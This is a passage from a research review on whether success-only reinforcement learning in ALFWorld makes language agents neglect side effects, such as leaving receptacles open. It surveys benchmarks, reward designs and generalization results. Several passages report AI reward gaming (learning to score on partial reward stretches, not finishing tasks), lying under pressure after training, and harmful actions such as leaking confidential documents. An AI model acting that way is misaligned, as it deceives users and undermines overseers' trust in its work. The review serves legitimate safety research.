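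The agent hardly ever checked whether its actions worked. When a manipulation failed silently, the agent repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually detected the failure later, when the next command it needed was missing from the list, and this delay added 7.4 steps per game. Checking would have taken few extra steps. Silent failures cut the fixed script's success rate to 33.6%, but a version that repeats any action answered with "Nothing happens" returns to 100% with fewer than two extra steps.

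In the last column, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.01 before training and 0.03 after, so the trained agent ignores failure reports about as much as the base model did. GRPO raised the smaller model's score from 0.07 to 0.30. These scores don't support the claim that reinforcement learning teaches agents to ignore results. However, a base model that solves few games may score near zero because it rarely picks the right action anyway, so equal scores could have different causes. Training also made the larger model respond more to its surroundings in general. Averaged over all the kinds of edit, its response to a changed observation rose from 0.23 to 0.50.

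Chen and Chen caution that an agent may fail these tests because nothing like them happened in training. An ordinary ALFWorld game doesn't offer an action as possible and then silently fail to carry it out, so an agent would have gained nothing by checking whether its actions worked. They propose training a control agent on the altered games to distinguish an inability to perceive failures from a lack of exposure to them. Until someone does that, lack of exposure explains the 13 in 403 figure at least as well as learned neglect does.

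#### Carrying on without the task

The second study tests whether agents pay attention to their assigned task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, first posted in June, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop episodes and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent still saw its history, its surroundings and the available actions, and the prompt allowed it to ask a question instead of acting.

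Most models kept acting anyway. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, acted in 81.3% of its replies and asked about the task in the rest. Qwen3-8B acted in 98.5%. When the next move was clear, such as opening a closed safe it had reached after picking up a phone, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time. That fell to 28.9% when the next move was unclear.

Carrying on can be reasonable, since the history may reveal much of the task. This test also compares finished models, so we can't use it to measure what training contributed. For that purpose, Liu and colleagues used a second test in which they changed only the task. In one case, the agent is holding a phone at a drawer. In the original episode it next put the phone in the drawer, but the new task is to put two phones in the safe. The researchers counted how often models still chose the old action.

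| Model and training | ALFWorld, before → after | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Ministral-8B, imitation | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 1.4% → 12.6% | 0.5% → 2.6% | 10.0% → 34.8% |

Liu and colleagues tracked seven models under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded solutions, but only one, Qwen3-4B, under reinforcement learning. That one run comes closest to direct evidence for the third premise. Given the same prompts, the trained model stuck to the wrong action about nine times as often as the base model in ALFWorld.

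Some of the rise could occur simply because training makes the recorded moves more likely in general. A base model that rarely makes those moves will also rarely make them at the wrong time.

Liu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier word contributes when the model computes the next one. As fine-tuning went on, attention to the task description fell overall and attention to the current observation rose. The reinforcement-learning model showed the same pattern at the end of training. Attention is weak evidence by itself because words later in the prompt can carry information about the task, so the swapped tasks matter more. One fine-tuned model failed to follow the task even after restating it. It wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone in the drawer.

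Training can reduce this tendency. Liu and colleagues tried a variant of reinforcement learning that also lowers the probability of some below-average replies given similar but different tasks. The variant cut the rate of old actions in ALFWorld from 12.6% to 8.6% and raised success on task types the model hadn't trained on from 46.7% to 59.4%.

#### Why neither study settles the matter

LOOKOUT measures neglect of feedback, and Liu and colleagues measure neglect of instructions. Both make the third premise more plausible, since they show trained agents running through a routine without checking it against feedback or instructions. But to succeed, an agent has to track which task it has and whether it picked up the egg, not whether the fridge is shut. It could follow its prompt closely and still leave the fridge open, or ignore every failure report and still routinely close each door. Neither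 study recorded the state of the rooms after the agents finished.

### Would it carry over?

The fourth premise is that if training made an agent leave more doors open in ALFWorld, the agent would also do so in other tasks or when more was at stake. There is a good case against assuming this, because what an agent learns through reinforcement learning can be very narrow.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) reworded ALFWorld's instructions without changing the tasks. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" became "put a novel in the end table". The GiGPO agent's success rate fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, and most of the drop across the trained agents came from synonyms for objects. Given a full list of ALFWorld's labels, the trained 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms correctly,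 about the same as their base model, so training hadn't impaired this ability. But during the tasks, they often walked past the book when the instruction called it a novel.

A habit of leaving doors open could depend just as much on ALFWorld's stock phrases, and disappear when the kitchen is described in different words. Still, the same agent scored 61.8% on the reworded tasks, far above its base model's 15.3%, so a good part of what it learned did carry over.

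The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that agents learn broadly. Across 210 runs with rare switches, the agent learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some but not all in only 19. In one run the agent never tried the hammer on a certain rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned something like "when the usual tool fails, try the other one". If a model can learn that, it might also learn "once the object is in hand, ignore everything else", though nobody has shown that ALFWorld agents do.

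A bias in how a model answers test questions can also look like a disposition. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality tests to 56 language models. The models differed consistently, but 81 to 90% of the variation came from a preference for one end of the answer scale, whatever the question, compared with 9 to 16% in people. Including questions on which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers makes it possible to detect this.

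Household tests need the same precaution. ALFWorld lists the available commands alphabetically, so "close" comes near the top, and an agent that favors the top of the list would look tidy. An agent that shuts every door it sees would also look tidy, unless the test included a cupboard that the owner had left open on purpose.

ALFWorld's instructions never mention stakes. An agent trained there has had no reason to treat a fridge full of medicine differently from an empty one, and how it would behave if told about the medicine depends on what it retains from the base model.

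### The missing count

The natural evidence would be a count of side effects on the same games before and after training. Nobody appears to have published such a count for ALFWorld.

*ARLArena* (2026) includes a related analysis of which kinds of command follow one another in ALFWorld rollouts, with opening and closing grouped in a single category. Successful episodes move from walking around to handling objects, while failed ones often keep walking. The analysis covers the order of commands but does not describe the state of the room at the end.

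The closest count comes from office software. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated assistant with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool is labeled by whether it reads, writes or does something irreversible, so a program can replay a run and check for lapses such as deleting a meeting without asking or sending the same email twice. On test tasks like those in training, the base model deleted or sent something without the user's confirmation 94 times. These are procedural lapses more than side effects, since the user may have wanted the meeting deleted. Training taught the model to act more safely with the tools it had practiced on.

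That result goes in the opposite direction from the argument about neglect because the model learned by imitating verified, careful examples and had no success-only reward to exploit. The study still shows that a program can count careless actions without human graders. It also gives another reason to doubt the fourth premise, because carefulness turned out to be narrow too. A version of the model that never saw the labels tied its habit of asking for confirmation to the names of particular tools, and lost much of that habit with unfamiliar tools.

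### A before-and-after experiment

Most of what an ALFWorld count needs is already public. The trained 7-billion-parameter model can be downloaded, and *GiGPO-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-ALFWorld* (langfeng01) gives its exact prompt. Chen and Chen also list public versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. Comparing the GRPO and GiGPO versions would be useful because GiGPO's discount should discourage closing doors, and plain GRPO has no discount.

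The base and trained models would play the same 274 ordinary test games several times each, with the same prompts. For every success, a program would compare the room's final state with its starting state. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin et al., 2026) already does this for simulated business tools, where updating Alice's address should leave Bob's unchanged. In ALFWorld, the program would count receptacles that were closed at the start and open at the end, and objects that had moved although the task didn't involve them. It would separately count drawers that must be open to receive the target object.

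The raw count of receptacles left open could mislead, because a trained agent searches better and so opens fewer of them. If the base model opens eight drawers per success and closes four, while the trained model opens three and closes none, the trained model leaves fewer drawers open, three against four, even though it no longer closes any. The experiment should therefore also report the share of opened receptacles that the agent closed again.

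Another difficulty is that the base model seldom wins. Chen and Chen's success rates imply about 49 wins in 274 games for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 259 for the trained one, and the 49 are probably the easier games. A fair comparison would use only games that both models solved. It might be better to compare single decisions instead of whole games. Chen and Chen's collection has 400 moments at which the agent has just reached or opened a receptacle, hasn't found the target, and ought to move on. At the moments when the agent has just opened the receptacle, one could compare the probabilities that the two models give to "close" in the same situation.

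Showing what the method does takes several training runs, not just one pair of checkpoints. The all-or-nothing runs in the puzzle world suggest that chance early in training can decide whether a model picks up a habit. If half of all runs produced the habit, the chance of not seeing it would be 50% with one run but only about 3% with five. At 15 hours each, five runs of the smaller model take a little over three days.

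**No automatic ending.** In the second stage, the game would continue after the goal was met, and the agent would have a "done" command. To keep the game running, the experimenters could give the game engine a goal that can't be met and check the real one in a separate program. Swapping goals is feasible, since Liu and colleagues replaced the formal goal in ALFWorld games without changing the rooms. The "done" command would be one more entry in the agent's menu of actions. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) prints a menu from a kitchen game with 28 entries, none of which ends the episode.

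The program would record whether the agent chose "done", how many steps after reaching the goal it did so, whether it tidied up in between, and whether it undid its own success. Both models would need a few practice games with the new command, because a trained agent that never chose it might only be unfamiliar with it. The position of "done" in the menu should vary, for the reason Meyer and colleagues give.

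Some games would use reworded tasks. In others, the instruction would add "and leave everything else as you found it" or raise the stakes by mentioning that the fridge holds medicine. A few would start with a cupboard already open, so that closing it would count as a side effect.

| Result | Best reading |
|---|---|
| Both models close the same share of what they open | A habit the base model already had, or no habit at all |
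| The trained model closes less in ordinary games, but as much as the base model when asked to tidy or told about the medicine | A change in the policy that stays within the training tasks |
| The trained model closes less everywhere, even when asked | A learned disposition to neglect |
| The models differ only after the goal, where the game used to end | A spillover from training into situations that it never covered |
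| The trained model closes more | Evidence against the argument |

I suspect the first or second row is most likely. In the game Feng and colleagues printed, the agent left the fridge open and never mentioned closing it in its reasoning, which looks more like a model that never had the habit than one that lost it. If the base model closes almost nothing, training can hardly weaken the habit, and the ordinary games will show no difference between the base and trained models whichever theory is right. The games that ask for tidiness would then be the informative ones, because they give both models a reason to close the fridge and can show whether the trained model ignores it.

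The same count would work for agents that see images instead of text, because the visual setup in *GTR* (2025) also includes a command for closing receptacles.

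## Whether habits learned from success rewards carry over

Even if training on ALFWorld made an agent leave more fridges open, this would matter in an office or a hospital only if something carried over from the text games. That could be a skill, such as searching the most likely places first, or an output habit, such as always picking a command and never asking a question. It could also be a general disregard for whatever the instruction doesn't mention.

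If skills carry over, success rates should rise in other environments. If output habits carry over, the agent will give ALFWorld-style replies where they don't fit. A general disregard for side effects would lead the agent to cause more of them even when it succeeds, so success rates wouldn't show it. This disregard would count as learned only if it were more common after training than before.

### Success elsewhere after ALFWorld training

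Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested whether skills carry over between four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and a text version of Sokoban. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one environment at a time and evaluated it on the others. For ALFWorld they used GRPO with the usual settings and rewards. They ran each experiment three times.

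The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its success rates there could hardly fall. The experiment therefore began with a round of imitation training on expert solutions from ScienceWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates before and after the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Reinforcement learning on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
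|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every model improved in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all the others. Training in ALFWorld cut success in ScienceWorld by almost half, although both environments involve typing commands to walk between rooms, open containers and handle objects. This is less surprising given the LOOKOUT results, in which a trained agent won most ALFWorld games using only the action list.

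#### What made some environments worse to train on

Liu, Guan and colleagues ranked the trained models by how well they did outside the environment they were trained in. The ScienceWorld model came first and the ALFWorld model last. The amount of information in each of the training environment's observations and the difficulty of planning there both seemed to matter. The researchers measured information by the number of characters in an observation, which averaged 1,572 for ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 for the other three environments. They measured planning difficulty by the average length of an attempt, counting failures as the full 50 steps. WebShop had the lowest average at 33.9 steps, and the others ranged from 42.0 to 44.0.

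Realism didn't seem to help. Pushing boxes around a grid did less damage to ScienceWorld performance than doing household chores did.

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and Liu, Guan and colleagues call the evidence indicative. A simpler explanation is that ALFWorld training did more damage because it changed the model more. It raised success on ALFWorld tasks by 61 percentage points, while Sokoban training raised success on Sokoban tasks by only 36. To check this, the team trained on Sokoban for twice as long, which brought the gain to 68 points. This model still beat the ALFWorld model on WebShop, 36.9% to 30.5%. But the longer training erased Sokoban's advantage on ScienceWorld, where the score dropped to 9.7%, compared with the ALFWorld model's 10.0%.

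The researchers also changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the attempts. An ALFWorld agent might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. This raised the ALFWorld model's score from 10.0% to 12.5% on ScienceWorld and from 9.8% to 11.0% on Sokoban, and left its WebShop score about the same. In a second set of runs, which began with a little reinforcement learning on WebShop instead of imitation, the same change raised WebShop success from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered Sokoban success from 14.0% to 11.2%.

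The added text is supposed to help by making the agent focus on what matters for its goal and ignore the rest. The agent might then learn to ignore side effects too, since a success reward gives it no more reason to attend to an open fridge than to a blue wall. The study measured only success rates, so it did not test this possibility.

#### A possible output habit

The loss was largest when the model had to give commands without first writing out any reasoning. Trained this way on ALFWorld, it solved 73.2% of ALFWorld games but only 1.0% of WebShop tasks. The lack of reasoning can't fully explain this, because models trained the same way on Sokoban and ScienceWorld solved 25.8% and 32.5% of the WebShop tasks.

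Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that a model without explicit reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. The model may also have kept issuing household-style commands in the shop out of habit. A 1% success rate is compatible with both explanations, and reading the failed attempts would help to tell them apart.

The imitation stage, which included no Sokoban, made the model forget less of WebShop but made its Sokoban performance more fragile. Sokoban training cut WebShop success by 56% without the imitation stage and by 11% with it. WebShop training lowered Sokoban success by 36% after the imitation stage but slightly raised it without that stage.

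This is the only study in this section that trains on ALFWorld's own reward. Its results are evidence against the idea that household training makes an agent better in general, but they don't show whether it makes the agent more careless. An agent that fails more often in a laboratory may have become worse at finding the thermometer but still handle it just as carefully.

### Neglect without household training

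General-purpose models already overlook hazards in kitchens. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, April 2026) added hazards to the kitchens of the visual ALFRED benchmark and tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families. The study did no training and reports no ALFWorld reward training for any of the models.

Each model took two tests. In the first, it judged a scene from a household agent's point of view and said whether there was a hazard and what it was. In the second, it played the agent and chose the next action. The instructions for the second test explicitly required the model to deal with all hazards before doing anything toward its goal.

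When given an image and a text description of the objects in view, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 92.5% of the hazards but corrected only 60.1% when acting. With images alone, it recognized 52.5% and corrected 33.1%. The table gives results with descriptions for this model and for Qwen3-VL-32B, the open model that corrected the most hazards.

| Hazard | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recognized / corrected | Qwen3-VL-32B: recognized / corrected |
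|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | a fork in the microwave | 100% / 92.9% | 75.7% / 0.7% |
| Fall or trip | an open cabinet | 76.5% / 11.8% | 16.0% / 4.7% |
| Fire | a stove burner left on | 100% / 100% | 99.5% / 71.2% |
| Property damage | a phone in the sink | 85.7% / 35.7% | 60.4% / 1.9% |
| Spoilage | an open fridge | 100% / 91.7% | 9.5% / 15.1% |
| Unsanitary conditions | the object for the task is on a dirty floor | 92.9% / 28.6% | 82.4% / 24.3% |

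Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always closed the fridge but rarely closed the cabinet. These results come from few cases because the cost of running the model limited the test to 100 examples. The 11.8% success rate for cabinets, for instance, would match 2 successes in 17 cases.

#### The supplied action history

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues used a planning program to work out a correct solution to each kitchen task, including the steps that removed the hazard, and rendered this solution as a series of images. At each image, the model received the list of correct actions so far and proposed the next one. Its proposals didn't affect the kitchen, because the next image always continued the planner's solution.

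This guarantees that every model meets every hazard, however badly it plans, and that one early mistake doesn't ruin the rest of the episode. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues consider this setup a best case and expect the gap between recognizing and correcting hazards to widen in real use. An agent relying on its own actions might get lost before reaching the fridge.

The scoring may have the opposite effect, because a correction reportedly counted only if the model chose the planner's exact action and labeled its purpose "Remove Hazard". A model that closed the fridge as routine tidying and labeled the step as closing an object would have failed.

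With descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reported a hazard in 87.1% of the moments that contained none. A habit of answering yes can't by itself explain its 92.5% recognition score, because a correct answer had to identify the right hazard. But the false alarms show that the model is not very good at telling safe moments from hazardous ones, and acting on all its warnings would leave little time for the task.

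#### A rival explanation for careless agents

Many of the wrong actions were steps toward the goal. When there was something dangerous in the microwave, 55% of the errors were closing the microwave or turning it on to heat the food. When the fridge was open, 54% were putting the object where the task required it. When a phone or a book was in the sink, the most common error was turning on the faucet.

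These behaviors appear here in models with no reported training on ALFWorld's success reward, although that reward would be an obvious possible cause if an ALFWorld-trained agent showed them.

Inability explains only part of the failure to correct hazards. In another experiment, one copy of a model looked for hazards and passed its assessment to a second copy, which chose the action. With this help, Qwen3-VL-32B corrected 71.1% of the microwave hazards instead of 0.7%. It could evidently remove a fork from a microwave but usually didn't without the assessment. With the same help, however, its correction rate for lit burners fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

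Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the weaker models, is a version of Qwen2.5 that can read images. It is therefore closely related to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the usual starting point for ALFWorld training. Even with descriptions, it closed only 20.6% of open fridges and 3.3% of open cabinets. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves similarly, an ALFWorld agent that leaves cabinets open may just be doing what its base model did.

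Pre-existing neglect is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any carelessness in a trained household agent. Household training could still make models more careless, but a model that closes only 3% of cabinets before that training can't get much worse. Developers also don't publish everything about how they train their models, and some other success reward may have encouraged this neglect before anyone tested for it.

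The setting is very close to that of ALFWorld, which uses the same family of simulated homes. The behavior is a little less close to avoiding side effects, because the fork was already in the microwave, whereas the agent causes side effects itself. An agent might clean up after itself and still ignore problems it finds, or the reverse.

### More checking after training on office tasks

Training on the final result can also be followed by more careful work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (August 2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues describe training a model on 363 office tasks, such as finding information across several files and producing a spreadsheet, none of which involved software engineering. After training, the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and it tested its work much more often.

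#### What the reward measured

The reward was broader than ALFWorld's. A program checked the final state, such as the files the agent had to produce, against a list of criteria. The main part of the reward was the share of criteria met, so an agent that met eight of ten got 0.8 for that part.

A companion paper, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, gives the rest of the formula. If $r_g$ is the share of criteria met and $e$ is a score for effort, the reward is

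$$r = \begin{cases} r_g & \text{if } r_g \geq 0.5 \\ \max(r_g, e) & \text{if } r_g < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The effort score gives 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending the run normally and 0.05 for using several different tools, so it can't exceed 0.40. An agent that earned the full effort score but met only two of ten criteria would get 0.40 instead of 0.20. The effort score makes no difference for an agent that meets at least half of the criteria.

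Neither part rewarded the agent for checking its work. Mehta and colleagues also tried an earlier version that rewarded stretches of a run, but they dropped it because the model learned to do well on those stretches instead of finishing the task.

#### What changed

Ritchie and colleagues compared the base and trained models on 731 programming tasks. The trained model ran a formal test, meaning a command that starts a standard testing program, in 73.3% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the base model. It also ran its first test earlier, and it kept editing after a test passed more often.

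Two pairs of runs show how the base and trained models differed in checking their work. In a library task, the base model read only part of a spreadsheet, listed 44 books from it, and checked the list by reading it back. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. In a programming task, both models had to move some functions to a new place. The base model checked that the functions were available there, while the trained model also looked for code that still called them in the old place. Ritchie and colleagues picked these examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples don't show how common the change was.

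The trained model also wrote less code, adding an average of 112 lines per solution, compared with 416 for the base model. Of all the measurements, this is the closest to a count of side effects, because unnecessary code is a change that nobody requested. But a short solution can also be incomplete, so Ritchie and colleagues are right not to treat smaller as better.

#### Why checking paid

Checking was useful in the office tasks because missing a requirement lowered the reward. The agent decided when to end its run, and the grader then evaluated its output, so an agent that noticed a missing author before ending the run could raise its score. An ALFWorld game ends automatically when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent gains nothing by checking whether it has finished.

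Checking affected whether the office task succeeded, as invalid actions did in Fei and colleagues' training. Closing a fridge in ALFWorld doesn't affect success, so the office result gives no reason to expect that success rewards will teach tidiness. Similarly, an office grader that examines only the requested spreadsheet would miss a file the agent had deleted elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up the habit of testing from them. Ritchie and colleagues trained one model once and did not measure the effects of the two stages separately. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such tasks produce broad improvements.

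Office and coding tasks differ greatly from household games. They usually take 30 to 40 tool calls, have several requirements each, and give no signal when the agent has succeeded. Still, the study weakens the argument that rewards based on final results always produce an agent that stops making an effort once the work looks finished.

### Whether earlier caution survives later training

If developers taught a model to be careful before training it with success rewards, it might stay careful afterward. Two relevant studies support different conclusions.

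#### Caution that mostly persisted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave something important unsaid. For example, when a user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, the agent should infer that it must keep important files, which amounts to an unstated frame condition.

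A second language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness. Like a success reward, the helpfulness score therefore measured how well the agent did what the user asked, without accounting for the risks.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of recorded runs of the same task. It makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring run in each pair and less likely to produce the other. The model does not attempt the tasks during training.

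All 19 open models that Plaut tested initially scored poorly on safety. They tended to act at the first opportunity when they should have looked for more information. One of them was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the usual base model for ALFWorld. When a user asked it to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose, it guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be. This is further evidence of neglect in the base model before any household training.

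To measure how much of the improvement survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model. $S$ had safety training only, $H$ had helpfulness training only, and $SH$ had safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share that persisted was

$$\frac{\text{safety}(SH) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}.$$

If the safety scores were 2.6 for $S$, 1.4 for $H$ and 2.4 for $SH$, the result would be (2.4 − 1.4)/(2.6 − 1.4) = 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average over four models was 84%. In the opposite order, safety training removed nearly all the earlier gains in helpfulness.

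This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a household agent to be tidy before training it to succeed at tasks, but there are two main reasons for doubt. First, the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would have left any earlier habit in place. Plaut considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. Second, a model that learns from fixed recordings can't discover its own shortcuts, whereas an ALFWorld agent plays thousands of games and could learn to leave the fridge door open.

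Other work has found less persistence. Plaut cites two 2025 studies, by Zhan and colleagues and by Hahm and colleagues, in which training agents to be more capable or helpful made them less safe. Those studies measured whether agents complied with harmful requests, which differs from handling a legitimate request carelessly.

#### Honesty after ordinary bug-fixing

The second study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), used reinforcement learning. Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as "Be Honest". Most of the paper concerns rewards that encourage bad behavior, but in a control experiment, two of these versions practiced fixing ordinary software bugs. The training program restored the original tests before grading, so the agent couldn't succeed by tampering with them.

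The control ran for 50 iterations, each with 40 tasks and eight attempts per task. Khursheed and colleagues gave the models MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something it believes to be false, before and after the run. The table also shows how often the models took harmful actions, such as leaking a company's confidential documents, in a separate test.

| Version of the model | Lied on MASK, before → after | Took harmful actions, before → after |
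|---|---|---|
| Told to follow the rules because the constitution assigns them | 18.6% → 25.2% | 9.6% → 7.0% |
| Told to follow the rules because they serve American interests | 18.2% → 22.7% | 3.7% → 3.0% |

Both versions lied more often after training that had nothing to do with honesty, but did not take harmful actions more often. With only one training run per version, some of the difference could be chance. Khursheed and colleagues didn't repeat the control on the original gpt-oss-20b, so it is unknown whether training on bug-fixing would make an ordinary model less honest.

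The models also learned from the constitution to favor American companies, and they almost always did so before the bug-fixing training. Afterward, one version chose the American company 59.5% of the time and the other 77.0%, although the reward did not depend on that choice. Training can therefore have the side effect of weakening a preference unrelated to the reward, at least when the model learned that preference recently.

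The bug-fixing reward is fairly close to ALFWorld's, since both depend on whether the agent's work passes an automatic check at the end. The behavior that changed, lying under pressure, is much further from leaving a cabinet open, and Khursheed and colleagues didn't count unneeded edits or stray files in the repaired software. The closest household parallel would be an agent that had recently learned to close every door and was then trained on ALFWorld's unmodified reward. Nobody has tested whether it would keep the habit, as happened with most of Plaut's safety gains, or partly lose it, as happened with the preference for American companies.

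## Rewards and episodes that make side effects count

The simplest way to get household agents to shut the fridge is to make success depend on it. Designers can also subtract points for unrequested changes, let the episode run past the goal, or train the agent on examples of careless behavior. Each method would address some side effects but not others, and several make it harder for the agent to earn any reward.

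### Adding clauses to the goal

The egg task's goal predicate holds when a hot egg is on a countertop. A designer could add this clause to it:

```
(forall (?r - receptacle)
  (imply (wasClosed ?r) (not (opened ?r))))
```

The new predicate `wasClosed` would mark every receptacle that was closed at the start, so the agent wouldn't have to shut a cupboard the owner had left open.

The clause would also change when the game ends, because ALFWorld stops as soon as the whole predicate is true. In the egg game that Feng and colleagues printed, the agent put down the hot egg with its tenth command while the fridge and the microwave were open. With the longer predicate, the game would continue, and "You won!" would appear only after the agent closed both doors. The agent could walk back and do this with four more commands.

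Training would then count an open door as a failure, just like a missing egg. If six of eight attempts close everything and two never do, GRPO gives the six an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73. GiGPO's discount, which favors quicker successes, would also encourage the agent to close the fridge right away, because that takes one command and coming back to close it takes two.

The agent may learn to rely on the game's "You won!" message. If the egg is on the countertop and the message hasn't appeared, the agent can infer that a door is open somewhere. It wouldn't have that cue in a home that never announces success.

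The main drawback is that success becomes rarer. Chen and Chen's 7-billion-parameter base model solved 18.7% of the unseen games. If it met the longer predicate in only a tenth of those cases, and all games were equally hard, the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail would rise from 19% to 86%. Such groups give GRPO no learning signal. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which trains a model to run a simulated business, describes the same problem when groups are small and successes are rare. A curriculum like that of Du and colleagues might help by starting the agent with the egg already in place and one door left to close.

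Extra clauses in a success test catch only the side effects that the designer thought to list, as with the count checks that Abrich added to AppWorld. Conditions on the final state also miss harm along the way. In one task from *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot must put a handkerchief in a cabinet, and the safety goal is that nothing lies on the handkerchief before the robot moves it. Checking where the handkerchief ends up doesn't show whether the robot met that goal.

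PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, can express such rules because its constraints apply to the whole sequence of states. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that no block may ever rest on a fragile one. A program that checks these constraints needs the full record of an episode.

### Charging for every unrequested change

Instead of listing conditions, a program can compare the final state with the starting state and charge for each change that the task didn't ask for:

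$$R(\tau) = 10\,g(s_T) - \lambda U$$

Here $U$ is the number of unrequested changes and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda = 1$, three attempts at the egg game would compare as follows. The last column treats them as a GRPO group of three.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 10 | +0.93 |
| Success, with the fridge open and a plate moved | 10 − 2 = 8 | +0.46 |
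| Failure that touched nothing | 0 | −1.39 |

The untidy success still has a positive advantage because the failure lowers the average reward, so training would reinforce it, though less than the clean one. If all eight attempts succeed, four cleanly and four untidily, the rewards are 10 and 8 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so training would discourage the untidy ones. A penalty of 0.01 per change would give the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a small penalty is enough late in training, once every attempt succeeds.

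With GiGPO, the penalty must be larger. Suppose four successful attempts close the fridge before going to the microwave and four leave it open, and closing it delays the win by one command. The delay lowers the discounted return by 5%, or 0.5 points on a reward of 10. If the penalty for leaving the fridge open is less than 0.5, closing it has an episode-level advantage of +1 and a step-level advantage of −1, which cancel. If the penalty is more than 0.5, both advantages are +1.

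#### When doing nothing pays

Penalizing unrequested changes can make inaction the best policy. Suppose each attempt leaves two such changes, whether or not it succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its average reward is $10p - 2\lambda$. An agent that touches nothing gets 0, which is higher when $p < \lambda/5$.

With $\lambda = 1$, trying is better than doing nothing only if $p$ is above 20%. Chen and Chen's base model, at 18.7%, would average −0.13, slightly worse than doing nothing. Their trained model, at 91.8%, would average 7.18. With $\lambda = 5$, even certain success would earn no more than doing nothing.

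GRPO could push a weak model in this direction quickly. If all eight attempts in a group fail, with seven leaving two changes each and the agent only walking around in the eighth, the rewards are −2 for the seven and 0 for the eighth. The idle attempt then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as GRPO gives a lone success. Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't help, again because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

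One solution is to penalize side effects only in successful attempts, with a reward of $g(s_T)\,(10 - \lambda U)$. A group in which every attempt fails then produces no training signal, and trying is never worse than idling as long as the penalty stays below 10. However, the agent receives no penalty for side effects in games it fails, however severe they are. Another option is to introduce the penalty only after the agent wins most of its games.

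Something similar happened in text generation in *RLNVR* (2025), where separate penalties for echoing, repetition, low diversity and empty replies together outweighed the positive reward, and the model fell back on echoing its prompt. *RLNVR* cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommends that their total never exceed half of a typical positive reward. This rule doesn't account for how often the agent earns the reward, so it would allow a total penalty of 5 in the household example, where 2 was already too much for the base model.

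#### A state comparison in use

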